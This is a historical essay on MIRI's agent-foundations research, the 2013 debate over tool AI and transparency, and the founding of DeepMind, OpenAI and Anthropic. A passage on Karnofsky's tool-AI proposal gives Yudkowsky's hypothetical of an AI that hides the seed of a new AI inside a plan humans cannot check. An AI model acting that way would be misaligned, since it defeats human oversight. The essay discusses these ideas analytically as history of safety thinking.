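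But ignorance about the architecture can't fully explain the focus on theory, because Muehlhauser already suspected that the fastest route to AGI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other narrow techniques. He and Yudkowsky thought such a system would be nearly impossible to make safe after it was built. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, which engineers design around safety guarantees from the beginning, even though this takes extra effort. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to an AGI project thirty years later and handing over results that would fix it.

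This premise affected careers more directly than any other. If outsiders can add safety to a finished system, a believer should publish useful methods or take a job with whichever developer is ahead. Otherwise, the believer needs a project committed to safety from the start, and Yudkowsky saw no such project in 2013. Steinhardt took a position in between. He argued that the more technical work safety researchers do, the later in a system's development they can introduce the results, while building safety in from the start takes less technical work but much more persuasion of the developers.

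Yudkowsky did not expect anyone else to take up the problem. When Steinhardt said that companies would have strong commercial reasons to find ways of giving AI complicated goals, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in thirty years. OpenAI began training systems on human feedback about their behaviour only a few years later, although people still disagree about whether this addresses the problem Yudkowsky meant.

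Money also mattered, though it probably explains less. A mathematician needs little more than a salary and a whiteboard, which the institute's few donors could pay for. A richer institute might have opened a machine-learning laboratory. MIRI's later behaviour offers a rough test of this. In 2017 it had new funding and began to hire software engineers, but its view of what a safe AI would need did not change. It looked for new foundations that could replace the usual methods and whose workings people could understand, rather than trying to make ordinary machine learning safe.

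Muehlhauser said he had also chosen mathematics because of the people it attracted. Very able people came to MIRI more readily for technical problems than for strategy, he said, and universities took the technical work more seriously. Other groups had taken over strategy and community-building. He also expected to learn some strategic facts only by trying to design a Friendly AI, such as how much harder it is to build than an unfriendly one. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. If MIRI had attracted mostly engineers, it could have held the same beliefs about takeoff and second tries and still have spent its time writing software. Muehlhauser's account is the clearest sign that recruitment influenced the strategy.

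### Simplify until you can see what you don't understand

The research that followed became known as agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoners as groundwork for alignment. In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, as saying that MIRI guided this research by asking what people would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler.

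A programmer with unlimited computing power could write a perfect chess program on a single page by having it examine every possible continuation to the end of the game. No real computer can run that program, but it makes clear what a practical chess program has to approximate. Nobody knew how to write even an impractical program of this kind for an AI that would reliably pursue a goal in the real world while improving its own code. This was true even if the goal was as simple as making as many diamonds as possible, rather than the whole of human values. Something more basic was missing than fast computers or answers to moral philosophy, and MIRI wanted to find out what it was.

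Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2013, using programs that prove theorems as his example. He distrusted anyone who tried to build one by combining clever tricks without knowing how it would work with infinite computing power. But a researcher who starts from the idealized case may simplify away the difficulty that matters, or solve a problem that will never arise in a real machine.

### Two programs that prove each other trustworthy

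One of the best-known results of this kind concerns the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns an extra point whatever the other player does, so according to standard game theory both should defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

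Suppose the players are computer programs, and each can read the other's code before it chooses. Researchers around MIRI studied a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. This program is hard to exploit. If its opponent always defects, it will find no proof of cooperation, assuming the mathematics it uses is sound, so it will defect too.

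The outcome is much less clear when two such programs meet. Each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's choice, which depends in turn on what the other can prove. If each ran the other's code to see the result, neither would ever finish. Proofs avoid this problem because they can establish what a program will do without running it. Still, one might guess that both programs would search for a proof, find none and defect.

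In fact both cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Take a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and any statement X. Löb showed that if the system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X itself. Let X be the statement "both programs cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that X is provable.
2. Then there is a proof that program A cooperates, and there is a proof that program B cooperates.
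3. A cooperates whenever it finds a proof that B cooperates, and B cooperates whenever it finds a proof that A does. So both cooperate, and X is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the two programs' code and simple logic, so the formal system can carry them out itself. It can therefore prove "if X is provable, then X is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove X.
6. Each program, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Both cooperate.

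The two programs do not have to be identical, as long as each follows the rule. If the search has a fixed limit, the argument needs a version of the theorem that tracks proof length.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence, S, which means "if S is provable, then X is true". If S is provable, the system can check the proof and so also prove that S is provable. Combining S with the fact that S is provable gives a proof of X, and by the starting assumption X is then true. This reasoning shows that X is true if S is provable, which is what S means, so it has proved S. Since S is provable, X follows.

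Löb's theorem also caused trouble for MIRI's work on AIs that build their own successors. An AI might want to build a more capable successor, but only if it can prove the successor safe. The simplest way is to reason that whatever the successor proves is true. If the two use the same formal system, the AI then has to accept "if X is provable, then X is true" for every X. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every X, including false ones. A consistent AI therefore cannot trust a successor with an equally strong formal system in this way. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky liked the problem because it was sharply defined, and he thought MIRI had to get problems at least half solved before it could hand them to outsiders.

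Agent foundations produced other respectable mathematics. Christiano and colleagues found a way for a system to assign probabilities to the truth of its own statements. One professor of logic told Ngo that this result should be in every textbook on the subject. Scott Garrabrant later led work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. MIRI counted it as serious progress on at least two of its main open problems.

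Its usefulness for safety is less certain. The cooperating programs can reason about each other because each has short, readable code. A modern neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that its makers set by training, and nobody can prove much about it. One early contributor, credited with the main result in the paper on cooperating programs, wrote in 2026 that he saw little connection between agent foundations and the AIs that companies now develop, though he still enjoyed it enormously as mathematics. Ngo hopes that a theory of agents could still help people align neural networks. When a critic objected that intelligence is probably too messy for theories like those of physics, Ngo answered that motion must have looked just as messy before Newton. That is a fair reason to keep trying, but many messy subjects still have no such theory.

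### Karnofsky's critique and the conversation of 2013

The best-known outside challenge to the plan came in May 2012, when Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong. He declined to recommend the institute to donors, partly because of its management and thin record, but his most interesting reasons concerned the Friendly AI plan itself. He thought it would be extremely dangerous to give a superintelligence a supposedly Friendly goal and release it, because the theory behind the goal might contain an unnoticed mistake. He also objected that the institute's case relied on many specific assumptions all being true.

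Karnofsky's other main objection was that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that proposes plans for people to accept or reject. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and the driver decides whether to follow it. If advanced AI could work the same way, much of the theory of Friendly AI might be unnecessary.

By the time of the 2013 meeting, the two sides had been arguing about this for over a year. Yudkowsky did not think people would stay in control. He expected a very advanced system's plans to be too complicated to check, and expected people to follow them anyway because they worked. He imagined asking for the design of a facility to cure malaria and getting one that contained the seed of a new AI, labeled something like "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". He thought rules against particular tricks would fail because the drives Omohundro described would keep producing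 new ones. Karnofsky agreed that complexity was a good objection, but said he had never offered the tool as a finished design. He thought it still deserved serious attention because people already built most software as tools.

Amodei thought engineers could make the system report what it expected to happen if they followed its plan, and so catch the hidden AI. He thought the whole dispute depended on transparency, meaning how easily people can see what goes on inside an AI and how hard they will try. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was too. This was about as close as the group came to agreeing on what evidence would settle the dispute, and it pointed towards experiments on real systems.

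The table gives the five participants. Their later careers are the reason that so many people still read the transcript.

| Participant | Post in October 2013 | View of MIRI's plan | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow, MIRI | Safety must shape the design from the start, so theory comes first | Stayed at MIRI |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director, MIRI | Agreed, but with less certainty and for more reasons | Grant-making at Open Philanthropy |
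| Holden Karnofsky | Co-CEO, GiveWell | Better AI tools will make many of the problems easier later | Led Open Philanthropy, then joined Anthropic |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Graduate student in computer science, Stanford | Statistical methods can be robust, and logical ones are unlikely to scale | Professor at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Dario Amodei | Postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, Stanford | Transparency and human feedback may go a long way | OpenAI, then co-founder and head of Anthropic |

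Steinhardt and Amodei did not see why the difficulty of the problem called for more formal proof. Steinhardt thought that as systems become more complicated, proofs about them become less realistic, and that engineers need statistical evidence that a system will behave well under many conditions. Yudkowsky agreed that the outside world was too uncertain to prove theorems about, but he wanted proofs about the small core that controls how the AI modifies itself, where a tiny chance of error would recur with every modification.

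They also disagreed about a machine that only answers questions. Steinhardt and Amodei found one fairly plausible, but Yudkowsky thought that one without any goals would take about fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Nine years after this disagreement, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answers questions in ordinary English. Its release counts against his sense of what would be easy, although ChatGPT was far from the kind of system he was talking about, and companies soon began turning similar models into agents that act on their own.

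They spent much of the afternoon discussing universities. Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed schemes for Friendly AI never attacked their own ideas as a computer security expert would. Karnofsky's simpler explanation was that hardly anyone took the subject seriously yet. He argued that outsiders say foolish things about many young fields, and that the quality improves once a field gains some credibility. He thought academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem because it matters most, and that MIRI would have plenty of good researchers if it could interest them for any other reason. Amodei pointed out a circularity in Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky cited his grasp of Friendly AI as evidence of special ability, but the value of his way of thinking about Friendly AI was part of what they were debating.

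In a follow-up conversation that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt suggested winning academics over by starting from the bad results of poorly engineered systems. He would then point out that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, and present safety as the problem of avoiding unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar pitch titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited by it. Amodei later led a paper in a similar spirit, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which became an early step towards prosaic alignment.

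The positions these five people took in the 2013 argument match only some of their later careers. Amodei and Steinhardt trusted learned systems more than Yudkowsky did and went on to work with them, but Muehlhauser defended theory and then left it to give away money. Five people are too few to prove much about whether the argument sent them in different directions, and each arrived with a background that already inclined them toward certain work. The transcript does show that doubts about the theory-first strategy were well developed inside the community before OpenAI existed, and that people who later became very powerful held them.

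### How long MIRI planned to build the decisive AI

In 2026 Ngo began publishing a history of alignment research in which he praised the early rationalists for their intellectual clarity and blamed later researchers for drifting towards power and prestige. Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and long-standing critic of MIRI's plan, thought this was too kind to the early period. He pointed out that MIRI had planned for years to have a small team, with perhaps one philosopher on it, build a self-improving Friendly AI. He argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have funded an attempt to do that. Ngo asked how Dai knew that MIRI still had that plan in 2016.

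MIRI's founders committed themselves in 2000 to creating a Friendly AI, and in 2007 its official mission was still to develop a safe, self-modifying AGI. The 2010 version of the mission put more weight on theory and on humanity's general chances of survival, but in 2011 Yudkowsky was still saying "'Someone' is us."

The institute formally softened its position in early 2013. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed about the wording of the bylaws and agreed on a compromise: MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals. Muehlhauser wrote that June that he hoped building it would not be necessary. In October, Yudkowsky summed up the mission more directly as "just go do it". He added that the work didn't have to happen in MIRI's basement, but it would have to happen in a project with far more concern for safety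 than any he could see at the time.

After that, MIRI's intentions are less clear. By mid-2015 Yudkowsky was writing about a more modest target, an AGI that performs limited tasks and does not run the future. In its November 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI hoped that a project with strong security and a commitment to the common good would build a "minimal" aligned AGI, just capable enough to end the period of greatest danger. MIRI did not name itself as that project. Rob Bensinger, who handled its communications, later wrote that MIRI was not an AGI shop, and that people should distinguish its own strategy from the things it wanted some group in the world to do. Wei Dai relies on the lack of any clear retraction, and on a later conversation with Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. He remembers her saying that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI.

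The plan therefore lasted longer than the bylaws alone suggest, but Wei Dai's date of 2016 goes a little beyond the firm evidence. MIRI openly intended to build the decisive AI from 2000 until early 2013. It kept the option open after that, and Yudkowsky clearly still had it in mind at the end of 2013. The evidence for 2016 is one former employee's account, which Wei Dai reports from memory, while MIRI's public position was that someone else could build the AI. Ngo later wrote in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, MIRI did mean to build AGI, citing Wei Dai's comment.

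### Would the plan have failed gracefully?

Ngo's main defence of the plan, which does not depend on dates, is that even if the plan was wrong, it would fail gracefully. Its first step was to understand intelligence, which is very different from spending huge sums on systems that nobody understands. If MIRI never solved the theory, it would never reach the dangerous step. If it did solve it, it would understand its situation much better and could reconsider.

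Wei Dai worried that a team might believe it had solved the problem when it hadn't. He asked who would catch a philosopher's mistakes if there were only one philosopher. He compared the plan with cryptography, where a proposed cipher becomes trustworthy only after many experts have spent years trying to break it in public. A small team racing to finish first and keeping its work secret could not get such scrutiny. He would have preferred to delay AI and use the time to increase the number of exceptionally capable thinkers.

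Members of the community had expressed similar doubts much earlier. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, posted on LessWrong in 2012, listed unflattering motives that critics of Friendly AI might have. Its author concluded that he could not trust the critics, including himself, and did not think "Eliezer and company" were much better at reasoning their way to the right answer.

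Ngo is right about what happened. MIRI's theorists did not solve their problem, and their failure left some theorems and no dangerous machine. But his defence covers only failures that the team recognises. The plan was most dangerous if the mathematics was correct but an assumption behind it was false, and by MIRI's own premises nobody would have had a second try. Karnofsky had made much the same objection in 2012. Theoretical research was therefore a fairly safe career largely because nobody put the theory into practice.

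MIRI thought that even theory might be harmful. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default. It feared that a better understanding of intelligence might also help people build more capable AI, and it wanted its researchers to be able to think without constantly censoring themselves. The policy protected a programme begun in 2017, in which engineers and researchers wrote software to test ideas for an alternative to neural networks trained in the usual way. They hoped this new kind of AI would be transparent and easy to align from the start. MIRI also continued its older work on agent foundations.

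In December 2020, Soares reported that MIRI had made limited progress on the new directions that had most excited its leaders, and that this research had "largely failed". Senior staff had become more pessimistic about finding practical new foundations in time. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others looked for something new. Soares was judging the 2017 programme, and he did not withdraw the earlier theorems or declare agent foundations worthless. But that programme had been MIRI's best attempt to turn theory into a machine that someone could build, and he had no plan to replace it. He wrote that MIRI was regrouping and searching for plans that might still have a chance of working.

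## How people who feared AI came to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

MIRI's theorists never built the AI they had planned, but other people who shared their fear did start building. DeepMind's founders met their first investor through the institute's conference. OpenAI's founding is better documented than DeepMind's or Anthropic's because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of its founders' private emails public. Accounts of the other two rest mostly on what founders and former employees told journalists years later.

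### DeepMind, 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis was a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy. Legg was the one who talked about extinction. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power". *What is superintelligence?* (2016), a beginner's guide, pairs that phrase with his later description of AI as the number one risk for this century.

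The later remark comes from an interview with LessWrong, in which Legg also said that human extinction would probably happen eventually, with technology playing a part. A journalist quoted in *LessWrong and AI risk mentioned in a Business Insider* called this "ominous stuff". But NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* points out that he gave the interview in 2011, a year after DeepMind began. The thesis is therefore better evidence of what he believed before the company existed.

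In the same interview Legg gave even odds that human-level AI would exist by 2028, a forecast he told TIME he had first made long before. When he met possible recruits, he brought up how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and watched their reaction. Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted colleagues who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. So from the beginning DeepMind selected people who took AGI seriously, though they could be excited about it rather than afraid of it.

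DeepMind's early funding came through the Singularity Institute's circle. *Book Review*, on the blog Millicosm, summarises the story from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and spent a year preparing for the meeting. At a party in Thiel's house, he explained that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two have the same nominal value. Thiel met all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider. Jaan Tallinn was another early investor.

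Beyond that one introduction, *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and shaping Thiel's early investments in AI. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first funding when it already aimed to build AGI, and he later argued strongly against building it.

Of the three companies, DeepMind least fits the description "founded out of fear". It is harder to say what its founders thought would happen if they stayed out of AI, and in 2010 they had no leading rival to overtake. Legg expected AGI within a couple of decades whoever worked on it, which is a reason to want careful people involved, but Hassabis seems to have been driven at least as much by scientific ambition. DeepMind's stated purpose was to understand intelligence and use it to answer the world's biggest questions. Mallaby's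 book may give this ambition extra weight, because he spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

DeepMind's best-known safeguard came with its sale in 2014, when Google paid about $400 million and agreed to set up an AI ethics board. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. *Book review*, a summary of Mallaby on LessWrong, recounts that Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked the time that fundraising took from research. In the sale, the founders also secured some independence from Google and the right to stay in London, according to another *Book Review* of Mallaby.

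These terms depended on Google's goodwill, because after the sale the founders had little to bargain with except their own labour. Google never publicly named the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether the board restrained anybody. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

### OpenAI, 2015

DeepMind's sale gave one of the world's richest firms control of the leading AGI company. That autumn Elon Musk said that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon", and that he was increasingly inclined to favour national and perhaps international regulation. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander collects such early statements in a post on Astral Codex Ten. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million for safety research, which was a very large sum for the field, though small relative to his fortune. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial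 intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. In February 2015 he published two blog posts about the risk from AI. The first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, begins by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

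The second post reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* called for regulation by the United States and every other government. Altman admitted that the more one thought about a remedy, "the less possible it seems". His precedent for controlling privately developed knowledge was SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that the American government had classified. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", since a great deal would depend on the first such machine. Someone who accepts this argument and believes he is one of the good guys has a reason to try to build that machine first.

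*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email Altman sent Musk three months later, on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the people working on it would be paid as they would at a start-up if the project succeeded. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation".

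By 24 June Altman had proposed a governing group of five people: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Researchers would earn Y Combinator shares, whose value did not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

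Altman had also been planning an open letter about regulation. In the same email he advised waiting to release it until the laboratory was running, with a message that the project had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off. The email is unusually direct evidence of a founder weighing politics against building. He chose to do both, but to build first. He may have been right that more people would listen to someone who ran a laboratory, but by then the request for rules would come from a company with a stake in them.

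#### The rival they feared

DeepMind and its owner dominate the emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought it probably had more than a 10 per cent chance of creating AGI within two or three years. Musk was describing a competitor, and nothing in the emails shows that Hassabis held such a philosophy.

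Most of the emails are about who would control AGI, and few are about whether anyone could control it. This focus affected the safeguards OpenAI's founders chose. They set it up as a non-profit, with no duty to earn a return, and promised to spread the technology widely so that no single person or company would hold all the power. Wide distribution might help prevent someone from using AGI to become a dictator, but it could make matters worse if nobody can control the technology, because more people would have copies of it.

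Altman did propose one rule for dangerous technology. In November 2015 he told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk didn't address the rule in his reply. He questioned the structure and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. Musk later sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit, and OpenAI publicised this reply in response. Altman's rule covered only release, but by the early advocates' core argument, a sufficiently capable machine could be dangerous while its makers were still testing it.

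OpenAI's plan to distribute AI widely drew criticism within a week of the launch. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because many people would then have roughly equal systems. But in a sudden takeoff, he argued, published research would help whoever was least careful. Altman had told an interviewer that many AIs together would stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people hold a few criminals in check. Alexander answered that people kept asking who would "use" a superintelligence, "as if it were a microwave", in a passage that the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* reprints.

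On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out sent Musk this essay, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the neural-network researcher they had hired from Google, accepted much of it. He wrote that as OpenAI came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science, although sharing helped with recruitment for the time being. Musk answered, "Yup". The founders already regarded openness, the company's most famous safeguard, as temporary. They did not keep this view entirely to themselves, as Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a milder version of it for *Wired* that March.

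In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they spoke to both Altman and Musk before the two men founded OpenAI, and told them the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares are recalling this later and have an interest in having been right, but their account agrees with what MIRI was publishing at the time.

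#### Money and control

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless compared to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to OpenAI, the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, including Open Philanthropy.

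By 2017 the founders believed they needed far more money. Sutskever told Musk in July that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only lacked fast enough computers. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Donations on that scale seemed unlikely, so the four men began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and clear control at the start, though he said his control would shrink quickly as the board grew.

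On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, so they would not accept a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it fitted his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from raising the question of control earlier. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

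The fear of concentrated power that had brought the founders together now divided them. In the negotiation, Sutskever and Brockman took that fear seriously enough to risk losing their most famous backer.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He then endorsed a suggestion from Andrej Karpathy, by then an executive at Musk's car company, Tesla, that Tesla fund OpenAI. Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February. VentureBeat repeats a report that he left because OpenAI was doing too little to develop AGI safely. Safety may have been among his reasons, but in his emails from those months he wrote about money, control and losing to Google.

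OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable mission to which he had given $38 million. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The law gave Musk three years to sue, and the jurors found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

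The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its founding purpose, as Goldman (2026) stresses in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal, with the core claims still untested (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested*). The documents are more useful to historians than the verdict, but they need to be read with care. The two sides chose much of what was made public, parts are still redacted, and when Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, he already knew that Musk was rich and what he feared.

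### Anthropic, 2021

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI some years after debating Yudkowsky in 2013. Yudkowsky and Soares say that before he joined, they advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger. By July 2017 he was leading safety work there. In an interview quoted by Alexander, he told the careers podcast 80,000 Hours that the team was him and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join.

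Their work was mainly technical, but they spent some time on how AI organisations might cooperate with one another and with policymakers. Amodei feared a race in which companies neglected safety to be first. He thought that the people then building AGI all took safety seriously, but that others would join once they saw how powerful AI was. He asked whether anyone could make the newcomers cooperate too, and said, "My hope is that we can."

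That year, five years before ChatGPT, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the company's executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. He suggested that OpenAI could form a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO to make sure everyone deployed the technology safely.

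The plan went nowhere. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Brockman could not see how it would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Hedley was a party to the disagreement and was recalling it years later. In a January 2018 email to Musk, however, Brockman wrote that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He wanted OpenAI to advise governments and put more effort into safety. But he made these points under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", and in the same email he planned a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

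Hedley's plan for a coalition would also have needed DeepMind and OpenAI to trust each other. OpenAI's founders had started the company largely because they distrusted DeepMind, and its leaders still deeply distrusted it. In that email Brockman described the Partnership on AI, an existing body of companies and other groups, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

According to Alexander, this episode and several like it turned Amodei against Brockman. Amodei led a faction that cared most about safety, Brockman led one that cared most about the business, and Brockman usually won. Altman promised Amodei concessions to keep the peace but didn't deliver them. Alexander clearly sides with Amodei, though he also describes him as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and as constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

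Other accounts emphasize different reasons for the break. VentureBeat mentions objections to OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. *Fortune*, which Alexander quotes, attributes the break to a perceived lack of safety in scaling up ChatGPT. But ChatGPT appeared almost two years after the group left, so the dispute must have been about earlier models.

Amodei, his sister Daniela and about a dozen other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. He told *Fortune* in 2023 that the people who left had shared two beliefs. They thought language models would keep improving greatly, almost without limit, as computing power increased, and that such models needed strong guardrails. They were not trying to stop OpenAI's kind of research. If the first belief was true, somebody was going to build extremely capable models, and they did not want to leave that to OpenAI.

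Much of Anthropic's start-up funding came from wealthy technology executives with ties to effective altruism, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by VentureBeat. Moskovitz had been on Altman's list of five governors in 2015, and Tallinn had backed DeepMind. Many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists. The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2020 that many OpenAI employees also subscribed to the movement's philosophy.

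Anthropic relied on company law for its safeguards. It became a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, and it later gave the power to elect some of its directors to a trust whose members own no shares. This structure limits investors' control more than DeepMind's sale terms did, but it still leaves enforcement to insiders, because only shareholders can sue a public-benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

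### Leaving to build a safer rival

Since then, people who lost confidence in one AI company have continued to add others to the race. Musk founded xAI in 2023, arguing that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He appointed Dan Hendrycks as its adviser; Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had organised that year's public statement on extinction. xAI has since merged with Musk's rocket firm SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said that a safe superintelligence would be its first and only product. Hedley's coalition would have tried to slow the race by agreement, but someone who has just lost an internal fight can start a company far more easily than form a coalition.

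### Did the founders invent the danger to sell their products?

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower frontier AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the American housing crash, called the push "self-serving". He thinks a slowdown would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from Chinese and open-source competitors, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. A company that calls its product a threat to humanity is also telling investors that the product is very powerful.

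People who make this criticism often confuse the claim that the founders made up the danger with the claim that they now profit from talking about it. The dates are relevant mainly to the first claim. Grace's chronology shows that the idea is much older than the companies, but the founders' own statements are a more direct test of whether they made it up.

| Founder | Early statement about the risk | Position at the time | Company |
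|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Doctoral thesis, 2008 | Academic researcher | DeepMind, 2010 |
| Dario Amodei | Debate with Yudkowsky, October 2013 | Postdoctoral biophysicist | Anthropic, 2021 |
| Elon Musk | Public remarks, October 2014 | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | OpenAI, 2015; xAI, 2023 |
| Sam Altman | Blog posts, February 2015 | Head of Y Combinator | OpenAI, 2015 |

Alexander argues from such dates that the marketing theory is clearly false. He is right about Legg, whose thesis could not have been meant to promote a company that did not yet exist. The dates are a little less conclusive for Amodei. He took part in a serious discussion of the risk in 2013, but he spent much of it doubting Yudkowsky's version, and he stated his fear of an arms race in 2017, when he already worked at OpenAI. Alexander also says that Musk had no business ventures in AI when he began warning about it. Musk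 had in fact invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, but he had no AI product to sell, and his warnings hardly helped the industry.

The evidence of sincere concern about AI is thinnest for Altman. His blog posts on the subject came ten months before OpenAI's launch and only three months before he proposed the project to Musk, who had by then made his own fear public. When The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's newsletter about the AI industry, defended the founders' sincerity in late 2024, a reader replied that Altman's conduct fitted someone who had used extinction risk to win support and dropped it once that served him better. The newsletter's author largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015, the year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. No released email shows Altman feigning the belief, though even his co-founders,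 who worked closely with him, questioned his motives in 2017.

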